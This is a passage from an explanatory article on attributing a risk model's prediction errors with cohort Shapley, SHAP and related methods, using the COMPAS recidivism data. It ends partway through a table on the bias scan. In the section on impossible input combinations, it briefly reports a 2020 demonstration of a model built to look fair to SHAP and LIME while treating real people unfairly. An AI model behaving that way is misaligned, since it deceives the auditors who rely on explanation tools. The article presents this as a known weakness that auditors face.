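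An analyst can also average the attributions over a group. For group A's 20 members without priors, the residual attributions are −0.055 to group and +0.365 to priors. Averaging over all 50 members gives −0.079 to group and −0.031 to priors. These sum to −0.11, the difference between group A's average residual (−0.12) and the overall average (−0.01). In this example, about 70 per cent of the gap is attributed to group membership itself and the rest to the group's higher share of people with priors.

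Averaging attributions over the whole dataset doesn't show a variable's importance, because they cancel. Group B's average attribution to group is +0.079, which exactly offsets group A's. The same happens for every variable whenever people match by falling into the same category, since the average of each cohort average over all targets equals the overall average. Mase and colleagues proposed a version based on squared differences to give one importance figure for the whole dataset.

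### Bins, small cohorts and cost

A match is easy to define for sex or type of charge. For age or number of priors, exact matching would leave many cohorts almost empty, so the analyst can instead count two people as similar if their values differ by no more than a fixed amount or a percentage of the target's value. The percentage rule is not symmetric. With a 50 per cent margin, someone with 5 priors is similar to a target with 10, but someone with 10 is not similar to a target with 5.

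Sorting the values into bins avoids this. Mase and colleagues use three bins for age (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and five for priors (0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, and more than 10). They cite research on related problems in which the benefit of extra bins diminished after about five, or about ten in a mildly nonlinear setting. They admit that bins can seem arbitrary, but prefer them to a second algorithm that decides who is similar, because bins let anyone see who was compared with whom.

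Coarse bins can shift credit from one variable to another. The worked example treats everyone with priors alike. If people with priors had ten arrests each in group B but only one each in group A, this could explain why those in group B reoffended more often, but the calculation would attribute the difference to group membership. Finer bins would reduce the problem but make the cohorts smaller.

Averages over small cohorts are unreliable. In the example, the reoffending rates of 60 and 80 per cent among people with priors come from only 30 and 20 people. If these people were a random sample from a larger population with no difference between the groups, a gap that large would occur more than one time in ten. A cohort of one has an average label residual of −1, 0 or +1, depending on what that person did.

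The five variables that Mase and colleagues use for COMPAS (race, sex, age, priors and charge) allow at most 120 combinations. With that many, the 5,278 defendants would average 44 per combination, but some combinations must be much rarer. They measure the uncertainty with a Bayesian bootstrap, giving every defendant a random weight, recomputing the attributions, and repeating this 1,000 times to see how much the results vary. The spread reflects chance variation among the defendants, but not the effect of choosing different bins.

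The formula has $d \times 2^{d-1}$ increments for $d$ variables, which is 80 for five variables but more than 10 million for 20. Exact computation is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known method stays fast as the number of variables grows. The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) introduces a faster approximation. It gradually reduces the weight of people who don't match the target, instead of removing them, and tracks how the average changes. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of people times the number of variables. The approximation performed almost as well as the exact method on a physics dataset with 16 variables, and it could handle a chemistry dataset with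 1,024.

The obstacle for COMPAS is a shortage of matching defendants rather than computing power, since five variables are easy to handle exactly. Even if the public file held all 137 answers to the questionnaire, few defendants would match the target on more than a small fraction of them, and most cohorts would contain only the target.

### Credit for a variable the model does not use

In the worked example, group gets +0.05 of the prediction although the model doesn't use it. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which concerns the values $v(u)$ and not the model's formula. Learning that someone is in group A raises the average label from 0.50 to 0.60, so group is not a dummy.

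Mase and colleagues give a smaller example of how this happens. They take three yes/no variables and the function $x_1 - 2x_2$, which doesn't depend on the third. When all eight combinations of the variables are equally common, the third variable's attribution is zero. When the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common, its attribution is about 0.03 for a target with all three variables at 0. The attribution changes, even though the function is the same, because the missing combination makes the third variable informative about the other two.

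Some researchers think that a variable the model does not use should always get zero, because changing it could not change anyone's prediction. If a lender's model does not use a variable, telling a rejected applicant to change it would be bad advice. Hama and colleagues note that this is why some specialists in global sensitivity analysis, who study how the outputs of engineering and climate models depend on their inputs, object to crediting unused variables. They often want to find out what the model itself responds to, so crediting an unused input would be a mistake.

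People who study fairness usually want a method that can give credit to variables the model doesn't use. A lender could leave race out of its model and still discriminate by using neighbourhood as a proxy, which is called redlining. A method that gives every unused variable zero would give race zero and miss this discrimination. Mase and colleagues call credit to unused variables controversial but essential for studying fairness.

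One side asks whether the prediction would change if only this input changed, while the other asks whether predictions differ between people who differ on this variable. An attribution of +0.05 describes a difference of the second kind and should not be read as an effect of group on the model's output.

The objection is weaker for residuals than for predictions. A residual depends on what people did as well as on the model, and outcomes can differ between groups whichever variables the model uses. If group A's members reoffend less often than group B's members with the same label, a variable missing from the model is one of the first explanations to check. Hama and colleagues treat a variable's importance for the residual as a hint that the model has a fixable flaw.

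Closely related variables cause a separate problem because the attribution is split between them. Suppose the worked example also recorded each person's neighbourhood, and everyone in group A lived in one neighbourhood and everyone in group B in another. Group and neighbourhood would get equal attributions by symmetry. For the target, the attribution of the residual to group would shrink from −0.095 to −0.05, and neighbourhood would also get −0.05, even though nobody's label or outcome had changed. An analyst could therefore make a protected attribute look less important by adding proxies for it, so readers need the full list of variables to interpret a small attribution.

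### Why ordinary SHAP drops the outcome

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is probably the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. It explains a prediction $f(x)$ by treating some of the inputs as known and filling in the rest. The common version takes the filler values from other people in the data, whether or not they fit with the known inputs. The value of a set of known variables is the average prediction over many such fillings. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this the interventional version and contrasts it with an observational one, which fills in the unknown inputs according to how they vary with the known ones. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the shap software package mainly estimates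 the interventional version and the shapr package the observational one.

It might seem that an analyst could explain a residual by applying SHAP to $y - f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. The trouble is that the target has only one recorded outcome, $y_t$, which stays fixed while the inputs vary. The value of a set of variables $u$ becomes

$$v(u) = y_t - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid u\big],$$

where the last term is the average prediction when the variables in $u$ are known. Each increment is then

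$$v(u \cup \{j\}) - v(u) = -\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid u \cup \{j\}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid u\big]\Big).$$

The outcome cancels, so the attributions for the residual are the attributions for the prediction with the sign reversed, and they would be the same whatever the person did. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, proved this for the Shapley value, which they described as "deviation-agnostic". They proved the same for two other popular methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the target, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference point to the target.

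In the worked example, interventional SHAP attributes 0 to group and +0.50 to priors for the prediction, so it attributes 0 to group and −0.50 to priors for the residual. Two people in group A with priors get the same attributions even if one reoffended and has a residual of 0, while the other did not and has a residual of −1. Cohort Shapley also gives these two people identical attributions, but it calculates them from all 100 recorded outcomes. If the reoffending rate for group A's members with priors were 0.80 instead of 0.60, the cohort attributions for the residual would change, but SHAP's would not.

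*Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect earlier on a simple curved function. The experiment paired the same input with two different recorded outcomes, one above the function's prediction and one below. Shapley values and LIME, both applied to the difference between prediction and outcome, gave the same scores in the two cases, although the errors had opposite signs.

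The cause is the fixed outcome, not the Shapley formula. Idé and Abe's proof covers the observational version of SHAP. Cohort Shapley with binned variables is also an observational calculation, made on the people actually in the data, but the result doesn't hold for it because it uses each cohort member's own outcome. An analyst could also train a second model to predict residuals and apply SHAP to that model. The explanation would then depend on how well the second model fitted, and Hama and colleagues prefer not to add a black box that may itself need explaining.

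### Impossible combinations of inputs

Filling in unknown inputs from other people can also produce combinations of values that no real person could have. Mase and colleagues give the examples of people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic. In criminal justice data, mixing records might combine the youngest defendant's age with the largest number of prior arrests. The training data will contain few or no such cases, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless, but those predictions still enter the average. In geoscience, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that filling in inputs independently can produce states unlike any the physical system reaches, which can make explanations misleading.

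The practice also makes deception possible. Mase and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration in which Slack and co-workers built a model that was unfair to real people but gave harmless predictions for artificial combinations. SHAP and LIME can make such a model look fair because they rely on its predictions for the artificial combinations.

Residuals add a more basic difficulty, because computing one requires an observed outcome. An analyst with access to the model can compute a prediction for a 19-year-old with 30 prior arrests, but not a residual if no such person is in the data. Hama and colleagues give this as a reason to use methods that need only observed data even when the model is available.

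Cohort Shapley never creates artificial people, but as a result some of its cohorts are small. Mase and colleagues argue that an average over very few people is still better than a prediction for an impossible person. That seems right, but it is less clear that such an average is better when a combination of input values is merely rare, since a good model might give a steadier estimate than an average over the two or three such people in the data. Mase and colleagues accept that possible but unobserved combinations could be useful, but they doubt that anyone can reliably tell from a sample which combinations are possible.

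### Dividing the loss instead of the error

Another approach divides the model's loss, a measure of how large its errors are. In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024), the attributions add up to the model's improvement in loss. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) divides performance measures such as mean squared error or $R^2$, the share of variation that a model explains, by comparing models with different sets of variables. These methods help an analyst decide which variables a model needs.

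Squared residuals are less suited to finding over- and under-prediction, because squaring removes the sign, so a false positive and a false negative both count as 1. In the worked example, applying cohort Shapley to the squared residuals gives the target +0.065 for group and +0.025 for priors. These add up to 0.09, the difference between the error rate for people like the target (40 per cent) and the overall error rate (31 per cent). The figures show that the label is wrong more often for such people, but not that its errors for them always overstate risk.

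Signed and squared residuals can therefore give different results for the same variable. If a tool made many more errors for one group than for another, but the errors cancelled out in each group's average residual, only an attribution of squared residuals would show the difference, so someone auditing a risk score has reason to look at both.

A residual can also be divided among the people in the model's training data instead of among the variables. Liu and Barnard (2023), in *Shapley Based Residual Decomposition for Instance Analysis*, retrain a model on different subsets of the training data and record how each training example changes the error for a given case. This can expose odd or influential records, but it requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model, and outsiders have neither for COMPAS.

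### Likelihood compensation

Idé and colleagues proposed likelihood compensation to keep the outcome in the calculation. Instead of dividing the error, their method finds the smallest change to the inputs that would make the prediction fit what happened. For a case with inputs $x$ and outcome $y$, it chooses the correction $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{[y - f(x+\delta)]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

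The first term is small when the corrected inputs give a prediction close to the outcome, relative to the model's usual error $\sigma$. The other two terms penalise large corrections and corrections to many inputs, with weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set by the analyst. Each input's score is the correction made to it. If a house sold for more than a model predicted, a positive score for the number of rooms would mean that the price better fits a house with slightly more rooms.

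Idé and colleagues tested the method on an office building in India, using a model that predicted hourly electricity use from the weather and the calendar. Around Thursday 19 October, when the predictions were badly off, the method singled out the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, meaning that the electricity use looked like a weekend's. That Thursday was a national holiday, which the model's calendar did not include. On a housing dataset with 13 inputs, the method took several seconds per case, while Shapley values took about an hour to compute using all 53,248 combinations.

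The method requires querying the model with altered inputs, which outsiders cannot do with COMPAS. It also assumes numerical inputs that can change by small amounts. One can imagine correcting a count of prior arrests by half an arrest, but not changing race or sex by a fraction. The scores are in the units of the inputs and don't add up to the residual, so there is no simple way to divide a group's over-prediction among the variables.

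Yes/no outcomes create a further problem because even a correct probability leaves a residual. The method would then compute a correction although the model had made no mistake. Idé and colleagues designed it for unusual errors in numerical predictions, where this problem matters much less.

### Causal attribution of a prediction error

None of these methods identifies what caused an error. An unusual value in one variable may pass through others before it affects the outcome, and a method based on associations may then attribute the error to the wrong variable. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* by estimating the causal relationships first.

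Their method uses past data to estimate a causal graph of the inputs, the outcome and the prediction error, which shows which variables affect which. It then fits an equation that expresses each variable as the influence of its causes plus random noise. When a large error occurs, the method works out the noise in each variable and calculates how unusual the error would have been if some of that noise had taken ordinary random values instead. The Shapley formula combines the results for all subsets of variables. The quantity divided among the variables is a score for how rare an error of that size is, $-\log P(\tau(r) \geq \tau(r^*))$, where $r^*$ is the error to be explained, $r$ is a typical error, and $\tau$ is a measure chosen by the analyst, such as distance from the average error.

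In a simulated test, Yokoyama and colleagues added a large disturbance to one variable, which affected a second variable and through it the outcome. Five other methods, including likelihood compensation and LIME, almost never identified the disturbed variable in 50 trials. Most selected the second variable, which alone was enough to predict the outcome. The causal method gave the disturbed variable the highest attribution. Yokoyama and colleagues also found that it performs poorly in some conditions, such as when the disturbance is small compared with the ordinary noise, or when the disturbed variable has no causal effect on the outcome.

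This kind of analysis would be attractive for COMPAS if the causal graph were trustworthy. The graph would have to describe how race relates to policing, arrests, age at first arrest and later rearrest, and the Broward County file contains almost no information about policing. An algorithm could still produce a graph from the available columns, but the attributions would be only as credible as that graph.

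The method also addresses a different problem, finding the cause of one rare error. More than a third of the COMPAS labels in Broward County are wrong, so a wrong label is hardly an outlier. Like a squared residual, a rarity score based on distance from the average ignores the direction of the error. Cohort Shapley does not identify causes, but it keeps the direction and requires only the public file.

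## What does the method find in the COMPAS data, and does it show a biased score?

Mase, Owen and Seiler applied cohort Shapley to the COMPAS labels and found that race lowers the expected residual for Black defendants and raises it for White defendants. A score that gives everyone exactly the right probability can produce the same pattern once an analyst turns the score into yes/no labels, so the pattern does not by itself show that the score is racially biased. In the Broward County data, a label equally informative for both races would have produced a larger gap than the one observed.

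### The attributions to race and sex

The analysis covers the 5,278 Black and White defendants, with the threshold at decile 5. Mase and colleagues could compute every defendant's attributions exactly because there are only five variables (race, sex, age, priors and charge), and they averaged these attributions over groups. The results for race and sex come from their 2023 article, which supersedes the 2021 paper.

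| Averaged over | People | Attribution of the residual to race | Attribution of the residual to sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 3,175 | −0.036 | +0.001 |
| White defendants | 2,103 | +0.054 | −0.001 |
| Men | 4,247 | −0.001 | +0.020 |
| Women | 1,031 | +0.003 | −0.082 |

Learning that a defendant is Black lowers the expected residual by 3.6 percentage points, averaged over all the orders in which the analyst could learn the five facts. Learning that a defendant is White raises it by 5.4 points. The largest figure in the table is for sex, although the public dispute was about race. The figure is large for women and small for men partly because men make up 80 per cent of the sample and the attributions have to cancel out overall. The gap between men and women is 10.2 points, close to the 9.0-point gap between White and Black defendants.

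Because Shapley values are additive, each residual attribution equals the attribution for false negatives minus the attribution for false positives. The tables in Mase and colleagues' 2021 paper give White defendants an average attribution to race of +0.021 for false negatives and −0.033 for false positives. Subtracting the second from the first gives their residual attribution of +0.054. Attributions to race sum to zero over the whole sample, so the averages for Black defendants must be about −0.014 for false negatives and +0.022 for false positives, which give a residual attribution of −0.036. For both races, about 60 per cent of the residual attribution comes from false positives.

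This check works only with the correct definition of a false negative. Both papers misprint it as a person who reoffended and had a *high* label, which is a correct prediction. The slides for *Variable importance and explainable AI*, a talk by co-author Owen (2022), give the right definition.

Some individual results differ from the averages. When Mase and colleagues attributed the label, race raised it for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant. For the residual, the attribution to race was usually negative for Black defendants and positive for White defendants. When false positives and false negatives were analyzed separately, a few White defendants were on the disadvantaged side and a few Black defendants were on the advantaged side. The article's example is a Black woman and a White woman, both under 25 and facing felony charges, with four to six priors each. Women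 like them are probably rare in the data, so this exception may be due to chance.

### Checking the group averages

The 2023 article also gives the average residual as −0.035 for Black defendants and +0.054 for White defendants. These figures do not match the data. *Demo*, a worked example from the Python fairness-auditing package Responsibly, reruns ProPublica's analysis. The rates it publishes for the same 5,278 people imply the following counts.

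| | Black defendants | White defendants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,175 | 2,103 | 5,278 |
| Reoffended | 1,661 (52.3%) | 822 (39.1%) | 2,483 (47.0%) |
| Labelled high | 1,829 (57.6%) | 696 (33.1%) | 2,525 (47.8%) |
| False negatives | 473 | 408 | 881 |
| False positives | 641 | 282 | 923 |
| Average residual | −0.053 | +0.060 | −0.008 |

The recomputed averages of −0.053 and +0.060 agree with those from Flores and colleagues' counts. The article's figures are almost the same as its attributions to race, so someone most likely copied the wrong numbers. When weighted by group size, the article's figures average about zero, as attributions must, but the residuals average −0.008 overall.

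For each group, the attributions to all five variables should add up to the group's average residual minus the overall average residual. This difference is −0.045 for Black defendants and +0.068 for White defendants. The attributions in the 2021 paper add up to about −0.044 and +0.069, and rounding can explain the discrepancies.

With the right totals, the method attributes 0.090 of the 0.113 gap between the two groups' average residuals to race, or about 80 per cent. The remaining 0.023 goes to the other four variables, in which the groups also differ. The gap exists because the shares labelled high differ by 24.5 percentage points, while the shares who reoffended differ by only 13.2 points.

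Responsibly also lists the number of defendants of each race at every decile, which makes it possible to move the threshold.

| Labelled high from | Average residual, Black defendants | Average residual, White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decile 4 | −0.159 | −0.056 | 0.103 |
| Decile 5 | −0.053 | +0.060 | 0.113 |
| Decile 6 | +0.049 | +0.155 | 0.106 |

Of the nine possible thresholds, decile 5 is the only one at which the labels over-predict for Black defendants and under-predict for White defendants. One decile lower they over-predict for both, and one decile higher they under-predict for both. The gap between the two groups varies less. It is 10 or 11 points at all three thresholds in the table, but shrinks to about 3 points at decile 8.

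Mase and colleagues take the attribution of −0.036 to mean that Black defendants "offend less than predicted". This is true with the threshold at 5, but the attribution does not establish it, because it measures a departure from the overall average residual and not from zero. With the threshold at 6, the overall average residual would be +0.091 and the average for Black defendants +0.049. Race would probably still get a negative attribution for Black defendants, even though the labels would predict too little reoffending for them.

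### Race and sex together

Breaking the averages down by both race and sex gives four groups.

| | People | Attribution to race | Attribution to sex | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,621 | +0.058 | +0.023 | +0.081 |
| Black men | 2,626 | −0.037 | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| White women | 482 | +0.042 | −0.082 | −0.040 |
| Black women | 549 | −0.031 | −0.083 | −0.114 |

The attributions to race and sex are both negative for Black women, whose combined attribution is the lowest of any group. For White women the two have opposite signs, and the attribution to sex is larger. Their combined attribution is therefore more negative than Black men's, a difference that comparing by race alone would miss. These sums leave out age, priors and charge, so they do not show each group's full difference from the average.

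Mase and colleagues conclude from their histograms that the race differences are "much stronger among male defendants". Among men, the attributions of the residual to race form two separate humps, one for each race, while among women they do not. Men and women differ less in the averages. The average gap in the attribution to race between White and Black defendants is 0.095 for men and 0.073 for women.

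### How certain are the figures?

In each of the 1,000 runs of their Bayesian bootstrap, Mase and colleagues drew every defendant's weight from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. An ordinary bootstrap samples people with replacement, so each sample leaves some people out, possibly including the few who match a target defendant on every variable. Exponential weighting gives everyone a positive weight in every run, so the method can also be used for a single defendant.

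The average attribution to race was clearly below zero for Black defendants and clearly above zero for White defendants, and the same was true within each sex. Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap of 0.113 between the two groups' average residuals. A rough calculation from the counts gives a standard error of about 0.016 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.14.

Figures for individuals are much less certain. The bootstrap results for defendant 2999, the Black defendant for whom race had the most negative attribution, vary much more widely than those for the group averages because they depend on small cohorts. The true uncertainty is even greater, because the most extreme of 3,175 estimates tends to be exaggerated by chance, and Mase and colleagues acknowledge that their interval does not account for this. A lawyer who chose a client's case because of its striking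 attribution would have the same problem.

### Why the false positive results look stronger

Mase and colleagues also analyzed error rates separately. They attributed the predicted label among only the people who did not reoffend to study false positives, and among only those who did to study false negatives. Race made a bigger difference in this analysis, and the attributions for Black and White defendants did not overlap.

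Of all Black defendants, 20.2 per cent were false positives, compared with 13.4 per cent of all White defendants, a gap of 6.8 points. Among only those who did not reoffend, the figures are 42.3 and 22.0 per cent, a gap of 20.3 points. A false positive is a defendant who got a high label but did not reoffend, and a smaller share of Black defendants did not reoffend (48 per cent, against 61 per cent of White defendants). Counting all defendants therefore hides part of the difference in how often non-reoffenders got a high label.

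The larger gap better describes the burden on people who did not reoffend. Its weakness as evidence about the score is that, like any false positive rate, it depends on the mix of risks in each group.

### Unequal residuals from a score that is exactly right

The mix of risks in a group affects label residuals too. In two invented groups of 100 people, everyone's true chance of reoffending is either 0.7 or 0.3. Each person's score equals their true chance, and an analyst labels everyone scoring above 0.5 as high risk.

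| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a risk of 0.7 (labelled high) | 70 | 30 |
| People with a risk of 0.3 (labelled low) | 30 | 70 |
| Expected number who reoffend | 49 + 9 = 58 | 21 + 21 = 42 |
| Average label residual | (58 − 70) / 100 = −0.12 | (42 − 30) / 100 = +0.12 |
| Average probability residual | 0 | 0 |

The labels over-predict for group A and under-predict for group B, although the score gives everyone's risk correctly and treats people with the same risk identically. This happens because the analyst rounds the scores to produce the labels. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 overstates risk by 0.3, and rounding 0.3 down to 0 understates it by 0.3. Group A has more people whose risk the analyst rounds up.

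Cohort Shapley does not remove this effect, even if the analyst includes each person's true risk among the variables. Suppose someone in group A has a risk of 0.7, and the variables are group and risk. The average label residual is 0 for everyone, −0.12 for group A, −0.3 for people with a risk of 0.7, and −0.3 for people who match on both. Group changes the average by −0.12 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added after risk, so its attribution is the average of the two, −0.06. It is also −0.06 for members of group A with a risk of 0.3. Group membership therefore gets half of group A's over-prediction, even though it provides no information about anyone whose risk is known. If the analyst left out risk, group would get all of the over-prediction.

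If the analyst used the probabilities as the predictions, the average residual in each of these cohorts would be zero, and so would every attribution.

Statisticians call the underlying problem infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes it in lending. A bank may apply the same standard to everyone and still see different repayment rates among its minority and White borrowers, because borrowers in one group may exceed the standard by more than those in the other. The paper's analysis of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina found that the problem could give misleading results in practice.

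Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the same point about risk scores in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that when the true distribution of risk varies between groups, we should expect accurate measures of each person's risk to produce unequal error rates. Making the error rates equal usually means misclassifying people on purpose. To bring both average residuals to zero in the example, the analyst would have to label 12 people in group A low risk even though their risk is 0.7, and 12 people in group B high risk even though their risk is 0.3.

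Conversely, a score can be biased without the bias showing up in the label residuals. Suppose that half of a group has a true risk of 0.7 and half has 0.3, but the score gives the first half 0.9 and the second half 0.3. It overstates the group's risk by 0.1 on average. The labels are the same as the right probabilities would give, so the average label residual is still zero.

A label residual shows what happens if people act on the labels. If a jail detained everyone with a high label, it would detain 21 people from group A who would not have reoffended, compared with 9 from group B. Someone may reasonably object to that even if the probabilities are accurate. They would be objecting to the threshold, or to detaining people based on a prediction, and a different formula for the score would not help.

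### How much of the COMPAS gap could rounding explain?

The same reasoning can be applied to the actual data. Among all 5,278 defendants, 63.4 per cent of those with a high label reoffended, as did 32.0 per cent of those with a low label. If these rates, written $r$, serve as the predicted probabilities, each label residual splits into two parts:

$$y - \hat{y} = (r - \hat{y}) + (y - r).$$

The first part is the effect of rounding $r$ to 1 or 0. The second is a probability residual, which shows whether people in one group reoffended more or less often than others with the same label.

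| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, $r - \hat{y}$ | −0.075 | +0.093 |
| Probability residual, $y - r$ | +0.022 | −0.033 |
| Label residual, $y - \hat{y}$ | −0.053 | +0.060 |

Rounding alone would have put the two groups 0.168 apart. The actual gap was smaller, at 0.113, because Black defendants reoffended more often than White defendants with the same label. If defendants of both races with the same COMPAS label had been equally likely to be rearrested, the label residuals would have looked more biased against Black defendants.

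The probability residuals in the table probably overstate the difference between the races, because the two labels only crudely summarise the ten deciles. The average decile was 7.4 for Black defendants and 6.8 for White defendants among those labelled high, and 2.5 and 2.1 among those labelled low. Black defendants' higher reoffending rate within each label therefore partly reflects their higher scores. Flores and colleagues, who used all ten deciles and controlled for age and sex, found no clear difference by race.

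Mase and colleagues did not publish attributions for probability residuals. With these two-level probabilities, the attributions to all five variables would have to add up to +0.022 for Black defendants and −0.033 for White defendants, the opposite signs from those for the labels. These totals do not determine the sign of race's own attribution, which could still be negative for Black defendants if the other variables' attributions added up to a larger positive number. But they do show that the published −0.036 and +0.054 cannot substitute for an analysis of the score itself.

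The finding about sex is harder to explain by rounding. In the invented example, rounding made the labels over-predict for the group with more high-risk people. Women are usually the lower-risk group in criminal justice data, so rounding would tend to make their residuals positive, but the method attributes −0.082 to sex for them. There is also an independent reason to expect over-prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that, for a given criminal record, women generally pose a lower risk of later violence than men, so a score that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk. They add that this is why some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, use sex-specific tools. Probability residuals by sex would be a better test than the labels, and they are among the first things to check in a wider search for groups that COMPAS mispredicts.

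### What a probability residual can show

Computer scientists have a name for the requirement that probability residuals average close to zero in every group. *Multiaccuracy*, as *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) defines it, limits the size of

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(f - Y)\big]\right|$$

for each group on a chosen list. Here $f$ is the predicted probability, $Y$ is the outcome, and $g$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The average is over the whole population, so an error in a small group counts for less. For the two-level probabilities above, the figure is 0.013 for both races. A group making up a tenth of the population would have the same figure if its predictions were off by 13 percentage points, so a low limit is needed to protect small groups.

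A group's average error can be zero even when the predictions are wrong at particular scores. If men reoffended more often than predicted at high deciles and less often at low ones, the errors could cancel. *Multicalibration*, a stronger requirement, rules this out because predictions must be calibrated within each group. Papers don't use these terms consistently. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) calls a model calibrated for a subgroup if the average predicted probability matches the observed rate, which is closer to multiaccuracy.

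A nonzero probability residual is better evidence about the score than a label residual, because it means that outcomes differed by group among people with the same predicted probability. A probability residual of zero does not show that the score is unbiased. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants, so it bases its risk estimates only on neighbourhood and deliberately ignores income and credit history. If minority and other applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the estimates are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas. The residuals would average zero for each group, because the estimates would still match each group's average default rate.

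Both kinds of residual also measure error against the recorded outcome, which may differ from what the defendant did. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest records perfectly and still overstate how often Black defendants offend.

### Why Mase and colleagues do not judge COMPAS

The 2021 paper does not call COMPAS fair or unfair, because important variables are missing from the data. Two defendants who match on age, sex, priors and charge may still differ in, say, criminal associates or drug involvement. If these differences are associated with race, the method will attribute their effect to race. Adding the missing variables could decrease or increase the attribution to race.

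The variables in the file also have problems. Barenstein points out that ProPublica calculated people's ages as of April 2016, not at the time of the assessment, so some people were younger than recorded when COMPAS scored them. Anyone who turned 25 or 46 between the assessment and April 2016 may be in the wrong age bin.

In the 2023 article, Mase and colleagues add that the data are "likely inadequate" for evaluating the true merits of COMPAS. They cite disputes over testing the tool on defendants awaiting trial and over the period in which to count new offences. They include the data because so many other researchers have, which makes comparison easier. They also decline to say which definition of fairness is preferable, and note that they cannot compare COMPAS with human judges. That comparison matters to a court deciding whether to use the tool, because the alternative may be a judge's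 unaided estimate, which could be more biased than a flawed score.

Owen was similarly cautious in his talk, calling the COMPAS results "not necessarily definitive". He wrote in his slides that cohort Shapley can detect redlining but could also produce false positives by flagging a variable that plays no improper role. He listed several open questions, such as which variables to include, which people to analyse, and whether to attribute the label, the outcome, the residual or something else.

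The 2023 article is not always this cautious. It introduces residuals as a way to study how an algorithm "unfairly over-estimates or under-estimates a risk", but calling the errors unfair assumes what the analysis would have to prove. Better data on defendants would resolve some of the objections, but not the one about labels. Even in the invented example, where the analyst knows everyone's exact risk, the method attributes half of the over-prediction to group membership.

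## Which groups does COMPAS mispredict when the search is not limited to race?

An analyst can combine race, sex, age, priors and charge into thousands of groups. ProPublica, Northpointe, and Mase and colleagues reported on a few groups chosen in advance. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2017) instead searched all possible groups for the one whose outcomes differed most from the predictions. Using this method, the bias scan, they found that the COMPAS deciles mispredict people with many priors, people with none, young men and some women. They found no significant error by race.

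### How the bias scan works

The scan requires a predicted probability for each person, so Zhang and Neill fitted a logistic regression of reoffending on the decile. Each person's predicted probability is the reoffending rate of their decile. The scan therefore uses probability residuals, without rounding predictions to "yes" or "no".

The scan defines a group by picking one or more values of each variable. The group "men under 25", for example, combines one sex and one age band with all values of the other variables. With six race categories, two sexes, two age bands, three bands of priors and two types of charge, there are 11,907 such groups. Adding the ten deciles as a sixth variable brings the total to more than 12 million.

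For each group $S$, the scan compares two hypotheses about the odds of reoffending, meaning the probability of reoffending divided by the probability of not reoffending. Under the null hypothesis, the predicted odds $\hat{p}_i/(1-\hat{p}_i)$ are right for everyone. Under the alternative, the true odds are $q$ times the predicted odds for everyone in $S$, and the predictions are right for everyone else. A $q$ above 1 means under-prediction and a $q$ below 1 means over-prediction. The group's score is

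$$F(S) = \max_q \sum_{i \in S} \Big[y_i \log q - \log\big(1 + (q-1)\,\hat{p}_i\big)\Big].$$

This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the best value of $q$ fits the recorded outcomes than $q = 1$ does. Suppose that 1,215 people all have a predicted probability of 0.60 and 72 per cent of them reoffend. Their odds of reoffending are 2.57 instead of the predicted 1.5, so the best $q$ is 1.71, and the score is about 38. A group a tenth as large with the same rates would score 3.8, so a high score can come from a large error, a large group or both.

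Scoring millions of groups one by one would be slow, so the scan improves a group one variable at a time. It might hold sex, age and the rest fixed while it looks for the best set of deciles. For any given $q$, each decile raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, so the best set contains the deciles that raise it. That set changes at only a few values of $q$, so the scan compares at most 19 sets of deciles instead of 1,023. It then moves to another variable and stops when no change raises the score. The final group may score higher than similar groups without being the best overall, so later versions of the scan restart from many random groups. Zhang and Neill can also subtract a penalty from the score of groups that take many values to describe.

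With so many candidate groups, some group will look badly mispredicted by chance. To correct for this, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes as if every predicted probability were right, run the whole search on them and record the highest score. They repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces a score as high as the one from the real data.

They also added errors to artificial data to compare the scan with a lasso, a regression that drops weak terms. The lasso did better when they put the whole error in one combination of two or three variables. When they spread it over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60 per cent of the time and the lasso about 25 per cent.

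### The mispredicted groups

Zhang and Neill applied the scan to the 6,172 people in the Broward County file. Priors stood out, so they fitted a second model that used the decile and the number of priors, and scanned its predictions too.

| Group | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Approximate $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictions from the decile alone* | | | | |
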